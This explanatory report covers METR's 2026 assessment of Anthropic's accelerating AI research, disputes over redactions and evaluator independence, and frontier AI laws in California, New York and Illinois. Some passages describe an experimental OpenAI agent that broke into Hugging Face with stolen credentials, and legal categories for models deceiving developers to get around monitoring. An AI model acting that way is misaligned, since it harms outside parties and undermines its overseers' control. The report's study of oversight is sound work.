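METR examined Anthropic's research as well as its models for its assessment of 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

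*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared: measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw staffing data and employee surveys.

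The access had limits. Brinsa reports that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models as part of this work. METR had tested one of them separately in September, when it had ordinary access to an early version of what became Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. When METR (2026) published those observations in November, it referred readers to the larger assessment, which used "much more internal information".

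Anthropic told METR when each model had become available to most Anthropic employees. This was one of the most useful facts evaluators learned, because it let METR put a model that never went on sale on the same timeline as the public ones.

In October, while this work was under way, Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access. Anthropic said the aim was to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It also named the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators.

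METR's reviews can still involve very different amounts of work. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August risk report, on models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, having started under older terms that didn't include the new access. They call their review relatively lightweight. So METR checked one part of the August report against extensive internal data and another part mainly by reading it.

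### What the capability index measures

METR needed a single scale for models that had taken many different tests. It used the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting the formula to the scores of many models on many benchmarks gives one ability figure for each model.

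A single benchmark can make steady progress look as if it is slowing, and the formula corrects for this. Suppose *s* is 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If its ability rises by one unit, it scores 73%, and two more one-unit increases bring it to 88% and then 95%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 15 to 7 even though the model improves by the same amount each time. An index can use harder benchmarks to measure the later improvements.

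METR compared how fast the AECI rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. At the later rate, the index rises as much in a year as it previously did in about 23 months, hence the phrase "two years of progress in one". The phrase does not mean that the models became twice as capable or that they now finish tasks in half the time.

METR's other figures give quite different answers to the same question:

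| Rate compared with before | Where the figure comes from | Old-pace progress in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest result under other analysis choices | 13 months |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 17 months |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the 95% confidence interval | 18 months |
| 1.9 | Main analysis | 23 months |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% confidence interval | 34 months |
| 2.9 | Highest result under other analysis choices | 35 months |

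The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and, as Brinsa explains, leaves out the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Ability has no natural unit, so nobody can say in advance whether the step from an easy benchmark to a medium one is as large as that from medium to hard. If an analyst assumes that the hardest benchmarks are far apart, the newest models will seem to have improved more. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so nobody can tell from the data which is right.

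The figure of 1.4 raises a different doubt. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for why including other developers' models lowers the result. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic is improving.

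Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. They based this judgement partly on evidence Anthropic did not let METR publish. It applies only to tasks with clear criteria for success, and is less informative about open-ended work such as deciding which experiment is worth running. A summary by the news agency AP (2026) soon dropped these qualifications, stating that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

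### What the unreleased models changed

Anyone could have calculated a trend from Anthropic's public models. Mowshowitz points out that those models alone would support a less dramatic explanation, in which Claude Mythos was one big jump and the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged. A single jump would put later models ahead of the old trend by a fixed amount, while a lasting increase in the rate would keep widening the lead.

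Including the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz, and made a lasting change look more likely to METR than a single jump. No outsider could have found this without access, because only Anthropic's staff could use those models.

Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it is. But METR does not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

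### Where the 80% comes from

METR also estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI itself, putting the share at perhaps 80% as of October 2026. It reached that figure by ruling out or discounting other explanations, not by using a formula, and called it a guess with substantial uncertainty.

METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of it by the following October. It was confident that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration. That finding does not address Tadepalli's argument, which is about the computing power used for experiments, not for training the final model.

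The interviews showed how AI might be having this effect. Brinsa describes one researcher who said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they tried far more ideas with AI doing the programming. But another employee thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up, and the staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI.

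In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work on average. METR gave these estimates very little weight. Under Tadepalli's formula, if computing power stays the same, progress doubles when research labour becomes about 3.5 times as effective. A twelvefold gain would make progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Employees may be overestimating their gains, or they may be saving time on work that was not holding the company back. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run to finish.

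If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Progress with AI would then be about 1.7 times as fast as without it. Further acceleration matters more than either number, because a stronger model can speed up work on the next one. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the following year.

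A different team with the same access might have settled on 60% or 90%. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said of evaluators in general that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Other researchers could repeat METR's benchmark calculation if they had the scores, but not a judgement based on fifteen private conversations.

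### Two versions of the August report

In a risk report published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code going into its products and that AI had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But the company did not believe AI had yet doubled the speed of its research.

In the private version, Anthropic thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low, but did not rule out a figure above two. METR had calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

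A reader of the public version could not tell whether Anthropic meant 1.3 or 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements. The statement that the speed-up was below two therefore accurately described Anthropic's best guess, but was not much evidence that the true figure was below two.

Two was an important number because of Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the two conditions of its threshold for dramatic acceleration, as they stood from July 2026:

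1. The company observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the policy changes since the previous report. The threshold covers what the company expects as well as what it has observed, so an estimate just under two leaves very little margin.

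There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's wording. The threshold uses a historical rate, but Anthropic's public statement compared the company's speed with what it would have been without AI. By that comparison, METR's central estimates for October imply a gain from AI of about 1.7 times, even though overall progress had roughly doubled. The choice of historical period could also favour the company. METR measured from March 2024, a period that included Anthropic's slower stretch, but the threshold requires the fastest sustained rate, and a faster baseline would make the increase smaller.

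None of this shows that the company was safely below its threshold, because the first condition concerns overall progress and the second requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, concluded in November, from the public evidence, that Anthropic had crossed it. Anthropic said in its share prospectus early that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and declared a few days later that it had met it.

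The public wording made the company seem further from its own warning line than the private figures suggested, but it did not conceal a model that METR considered dangerous.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's findings in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press. McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much, and acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check.

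The public learned about the gap late. The August report covered events up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared sixteen weeks later, on 5 November. If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic made as much progress in those sixteen weeks as it would have made in about 32 weeks at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee it, had the power to request an outside review but had not used it.

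### Investigating a break-in

Evaluators can also examine past incidents. After the experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR carried out what it calls a brief independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

The victim of such an attack can study what reached its own servers. An investigator who wants to learn why the agents did it and how they divided the work needs transcripts of their reasoning and their messages to one another, and the developer normally holds these. The transcripts can help show whether an agent thought it was still in an exercise or had good evidence that the target was real and carried on anyway. In the first case the developer might need to fix the test environment, and in the second it would also need to change the model. Evaluators cannot learn from a single incident how often agents behave this way. They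 would need records from many ordinary runs, including those in which nobody noticed anything wrong.

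## Who decides what an evaluator may publish?

METR's staff saw far more inside Anthropic in 2026 than they could share with anyone else. When a company invites an evaluator in, the two first agree on terms that determine how much of the work becomes public.

### The terms of an invitation

An evaluator's agreement with a company has to settle who chooses the questions, who pays, who may cut the report, what the evaluator may say about the cuts, and who can end the access. METR chose the question for its pilot study of four companies, but in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, it judged an argument that Anthropic had framed. Even an evaluator that chooses its own question needs the company's help to answer it. In the November assessment, Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

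METR takes no money from AI companies, but some other evaluators do. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better.

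Even if Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture, Accenture would receive about $200 million a year, or 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. It could afford to lose that, but Faculty might find it much harder. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers whatever they pay it for evaluation.

Anthropic wrote in its statement of 15 October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators who work in the company's offices on its laptops will find some operational dependence hard to avoid.

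The terms on which a developer can cut material from an evaluator's report have changed. Under the older terms, Anthropic could veto publication of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, but it did neither. The reviewers made small changes, mostly to wording, after hearing the company's comments, but kept all their conclusions.

Anthropic gave up the veto in the arrangement it announced in October. Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence METR. That was true of METR's conclusions, but Anthropic kept the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment.

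METR guards against misuse of that right with a principle it published on 14 October. It keeps the right to tell readers whether a company redacted anything, and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. Under this principle, the evaluator in the invented Larkfield case could have said that its doubts rested on figures the company had removed. Readers still wouldn't see the figures, but they would know that the published evidence was incomplete.

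Anthropic can also end an evaluator's access. Ruberry reported that the company had already declined to give a British government institute its latest model. A nonprofit has no more power than the institute to demand access.

### What the companies asked for

In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". Outside experts replied with a letter, backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, that listed conditions for the companies to meet first, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

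In private, however, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) on 13 October. According to the timeline in Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

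The companies worried that published findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators working in their offices could take what they learned to a rival. The two sides discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both measures would make leaks less likely, but they would weaken the evaluation. Employees are less likely to speak frankly about a problem while a colleague is watching. A ban on working at two companies would make it harder to compare them. METR's pilot covered four companies in a month, and under such a ban it would have needed four separate teams. If the ban had covered whole organisations and not just individuals, METR could not have done the study.

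Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' account did not apply to all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept a right to approve reports from new firms until they knew its models better. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking a say over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators can tell readers when the cuts are large.

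These replies confirm part of the story, which otherwise relies on unnamed people who may have had a stake in the talks. Anthropic's reply also seems to conflict with the terms of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which appeared a week later. The company had a veto over that review, even though METR had by then worked with it for a year. Anthropic may have been describing its practice rather than its contracts. But an evaluator who knows that the company can block a report has a reason to word it cautiously, even if the company never blocks one.

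A company has some reason to read a newcomer's report closely, because an evaluator new to its systems could misread the evidence or accidentally reveal a secret. But the company could address misreadings by sending comments and protect secrets by making specific cuts, without having a right to refuse the whole report. New firms are also the most likely to want to be invited back.

### What Anthropic removed in November

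METR's November assessment soon put the new terms to a serious test. METR disclosed at the top that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what the company wanted to protect.

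Anthropic had made no cuts to the October review. In the four-company pilot, METR reported that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. The most likely reason the November assessment differed is its subject. The pilot was about whether AI agents could slip out of control. The November assessment covered how fast a company's research was moving and why, and the best evidence about that is also what a rival would most want. A person with knowledge of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

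Readers can still infer that Anthropic did not soften METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, because METR was free to share them. Anthropic also broadly agrees with those conclusions, but its agreement is only modest support for them, because news of rapid progress two weeks before a share sale was not obviously bad for the company, although the progress did bring it closer to its own warning threshold.

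The details are harder to accept on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Because the evidence was ambiguous, readers have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting it as well as its honesty in reporting it.

Readers therefore have more reason to believe that Anthropic's progress sped up than to believe any exact account of why. Outsiders can compare METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace with the estimate of about 1.7 from the public models alone, but they have no similar check on METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the increase.

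### Friends, donors and the next invitation

Trust in an evaluator's judgement depends partly on its independence. Four days after Amodei proposed embedding METR, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not be a real check on the company. Gyges begins with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from Constellation, a research centre where some AI company staff have desks. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

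Gyges also doubts METR's financial independence, because AI companies give it free use of models that would otherwise cost a great deal. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start, but admits having no proof.

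The remaining objections are that METR is small and that Anthropic has power over it. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and its staff know that Anthropic can send them away. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a professional auditor enforceable oversight powers.

The financial argument is the weakest of these. Free use of a model is worth a lot to a small nonprofit, but an evaluator has to use the model to test it. The chain of donors is long, and Gyges presents no evidence that a donor influenced a finding. Donors' views could also push an evaluator towards alarm. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research.

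The social ties are a more serious problem, and closer access could strengthen them. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko that auditors get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and then find it difficult to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

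But Chiodo also says that auditors can do little with a million documents and mainly need access to people. The conversations that help evaluators understand a company also make them friends with its staff. Bank regulators rotate their examiners to limit this, which is much easier for an agency with thousands of staff than for a team of six.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. An evaluator beholden to Anthropic would probably have left out both findings. But METR ultimately agreed in both cases that the risk was low, so neither case shows what would happen if METR wanted to publish that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed.

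Part of Anthropic's answer is to limit its own discretion. Krywko reports that, under Amodei's terms, the company may redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a first proposal that reserves any right to redact has already failed on safety, and Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

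The ban on removing unfavourable findings would be valuable if someone could enforce it. Suppose a company's tests show that its monitoring software misses a third of dangerous actions. The company could redact this embarrassing figure by claiming that it is proprietary or would help an attacker. The evaluator can say that its conclusion depended on redacted material, but cannot ask anyone to overrule the company.

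The evaluators' own rules leave gaps as well. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, sets minimum conditions for independence in a standard called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical man who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers to hire him at four times his salary. American law is stricter about accountants, and bars an audit firm from auditing a listed company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the previous year.

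Forum members could close most of these gaps by rewriting the standard. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to address, because an evaluator that gives a harsh verdict may not be invited back. No rule about an evaluator's friends or shareholdings can change that as long as the company chooses which evaluators to invite.

### How far the bank comparison holds

In the essay that proposed embedding evaluators, Amodei cited a precedent in banking, which "sometimes involves regulatory 'supervisors' embedded along with employees". The comparison is fair as a description of where the evaluators sit, since American regulators do keep teams inside the largest banks. The legal position is very different:

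| | Supervisors at a large American bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The law obliges the bank to admit them | Anthropic can end the access |
| Records | They can demand any of the bank's records | Anthropic can refuse a request |
| Interviews | They can question officers under oath | Staff talk voluntarily |
| Lying to them | A crime | A breach of trust, and perhaps of contract |
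| A serious problem | Their agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove executives | METR can publish its conclusion |
| Their findings | Mostly secret | Public, apart from redactions |

Gyges called Amodei's comparison a malicious lie and wrote that bank regulators will send bank employees to prison. The essay doesn't show malice, and the prison claim overstates regulators' power, because prosecutors and courts send people to prison. But Gyges is right that an invited evaluator lacks nearly everything that makes a bank supervisor hard to ignore.

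Paying an evaluator gives a company little influence if it cannot choose or drop that evaluator. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its funding from their fees, but a bank cannot choose a friendlier examiner or stop paying after a bad report. Anthropic, by contrast, chose Accenture, and clients can usually decline to renew a contract.

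A bank supervisor can force a bank to change without telling the public. METR's only power over Anthropic is to publish, so each redaction reduces that power.

Banking also shows that legal powers are not enough. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not made the bank fix known problems quickly enough. Depositors could not have pressed for faster action, because the supervisors' findings were confidential. A 2009 review for the New York Fed found examiners too deferential to the banks they supervised, and Chiodo and Edwards fear that AI evaluators could be similarly deferential.

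### Showing the evidence

If nobody can guarantee an evaluator's independence, letting other people check its work is another way to protect the public. This is one reason Cotra supports evidence transparency. Cotra starts from the weakness of the science, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence.

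Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work less like auditors and more like scientists. They would form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Outsiders would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it found, but they would not have to accept its judgement on hard scientific questions.

Publication would help companies learn safety methods from one another. It would also let independent scientists help set safety standards, and these scientists might accept slower progress in return for more safety.

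Published evidence also lets other people judge the evaluators. If an evaluator spends two months in a company and publishes only one sentence about overall risk, nobody can tell whether it worked carefully. If it has to explain its evidence and methods, other researchers can find mistakes, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator. METR could see the answers to an Anthropic survey, so it caught Anthropic counting a missing answer as negative. Other researchers could catch a similar mistake by METR only if METR published enough of its data.

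Publishing the calculations makes Gyges's objections less damaging, though it doesn't refute them, because readers who can check a calculation have less need to know about the evaluator's ties to the developer. They still can't see which questions a friendly evaluator never asked, so publication can't entirely replace independence.

Redactions and staff shortages will keep evaluators from reaching this ideal. Even so, Cotra thinks a careful reader could interpret METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in about as well as Cotra could. Few readers could interpret the November assessment that well.

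### The case for keeping some of it secret

The best argument against publishing everything is that it could increase the danger METR was measuring. Suppose the redacted material showed which uses of AI had sped up Anthropic's research and which had failed. A rival could copy the successes, skip the failures and save months. If faster AI research is the risk, the evaluator would have made it worse, perhaps by helping a company with weaker safeguards. Cotra hopes that publication will spread safety methods between competitors, but it could spread capability methods just as well and, unlike redaction, it can't be reversed.

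Full publication would also reduce what evaluators see. A company that expected every document to become public would show them fewer documents, and its employees would be less candid about their doubts, so METR could end up with very little to publish.

These arguments justify hiding methods more than they justify hiding results. A rival learns much less from the size of a speed-up than from a description of how the company achieved it. Some results do reveal methods, and the companies know much better than outsiders which ones do. But OpenAI has published its pretraining loss, and Anthropic has published the rough computing power behind its models, though both companies thought these figures might help competitors. They decided that the public's need to know outweighed that risk, and they could decide the same about more of METR's evidence.

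The arguments also don't justify showing the confidential version only to an evaluator the company has invited. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

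Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a copy of the report in confidence by 11 December. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee that has to judge the risks to the country. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, since each additional reader adds some risk, but White did not give that reason in the letter.

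## What can regulators demand, and what have they done?

When Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for METR's full report, the company could turn him down. A company can't refuse a regulator so easily if the law covers the company, the model and the document. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws aimed at the most capable models. California's took effect in January 2026, the EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and the New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027.

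### What California requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify", and SB 53 became law that September. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that the state trusts companies to devise their own safety practices, because they have much of the expertise, but makes them disclose evidence that public bodies can verify. The disclosures should also help legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

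AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text of SB 53 in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Any company that has trained one, or started to, has some duties, but most fall on "large" developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company decides what the framework says on each topic, but must then follow it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

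"Catastrophic" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded control.

When a large developer releases a frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. The company may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the unredacted information for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. METR can tell readers that information is missing, but it has no power to make a company preserve that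 information for an investigator.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summary requirement is one of the few legal duties anywhere that apply to models used only inside a company.

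SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about how they follow their own frameworks. This ban doesn't cover most capability claims. Larkfield, the invented developer that said its model doubled programmers' output, could exaggerate the figure without breaking this law, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk. Anthropic's statement that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2" comes closer to being covered, since its safety policy treated a speedup of that size as a warning sign. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and Anthropic's wording matched its best estimate.

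Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. For a company that barely qualifies as large, the maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Smaller developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

### Whom the law protects

Under SB 53, a company may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

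Few people qualify for whistleblower protection under California's AI law, because it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and happens to discover a problem isn't covered, though California's general whistleblower law may still help if the problem involves lawbreaking. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

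An analysis for the California Legislature lists several of those late changes. Contractors lost their protection, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and confidential summaries replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models.

The new protection also applies only when the employee tells the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, so the sources who described unsafe internal models to Mills could not have relied on this part of the law.

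### Where verification is thin

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours regulation, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether a company complies. The group says enforcement depends instead on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this criticism, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to inspect a company, test a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary.

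Singer and colleagues are more favourable, calling the law a critical first step, but they want California to build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state will have to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. SB 53 does not separately require companies to report how fast their research is moving, the subject of METR's November assessment.

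The Carnegie study also shows how small this field is. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The office needs people who understand the reports it receives, and the companies can hire from the same small group.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Developers will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company may not understand an incident after three days, so the first reports will probably be rougher, but the state will hear about incidents that may still be going on.

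The act also creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, and lets it write rules. California's emergency office has much less room to adapt its law. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, large developers must file statements identifying themselves and, if they are closely held, their owners. They also share the department's cost of administering these disclosures. As with national bank supervision, the companies fund their supervisor but cannot choose a different one.

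The office's power to punish violations is less clear. In *New York joins California*, Davis Polk expected the office to enforce some provisions itself, alongside the state attorney general. But MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026) describes enforcement in all three states as the attorney general's job alone. None of the three laws lets a member of the public sue over a violation.

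Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Like the other two laws, it requires published safety practices and incident reports, but it also requires audits, which the others do not. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance each year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access, record-keeping and publication of the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

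This closes part of the gap in California's law, because someone outside the company will regularly check whether it follows its framework. A compliance audit is mostly verification in Brundage and colleagues' sense. An auditor could confirm that Larkfield ran every test in its framework and learn little about whether the tests were any good. The developer must have an auditor, whereas it can choose not to invite an evaluator, but it still picks the auditor and can look for a lenient one.

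MultiState sees the delay until 2028 as time to build the necessary expertise. At the pace of 2026, developers will release and replace several generations of models before the first audit. Developers that break the Illinois law face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

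### The break-in that didn't have to be reported

In July 2026, OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Legislators had worried about this kind of event, but California concluded that it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definitions explain how that could happen. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

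1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model and a person dies or suffers injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

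Breaking into another company's servers does not by itself meet any of these criteria. The second and third require harm of a different scale or kind. The fourth excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and OpenAI was testing the model's hacking ability at the time. Most of the criteria apply only after someone has been hurt, although regulators can learn a great deal from a near miss about what may happen next.

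OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho's publication that Newsom should have signed the stricter 2024 bill.

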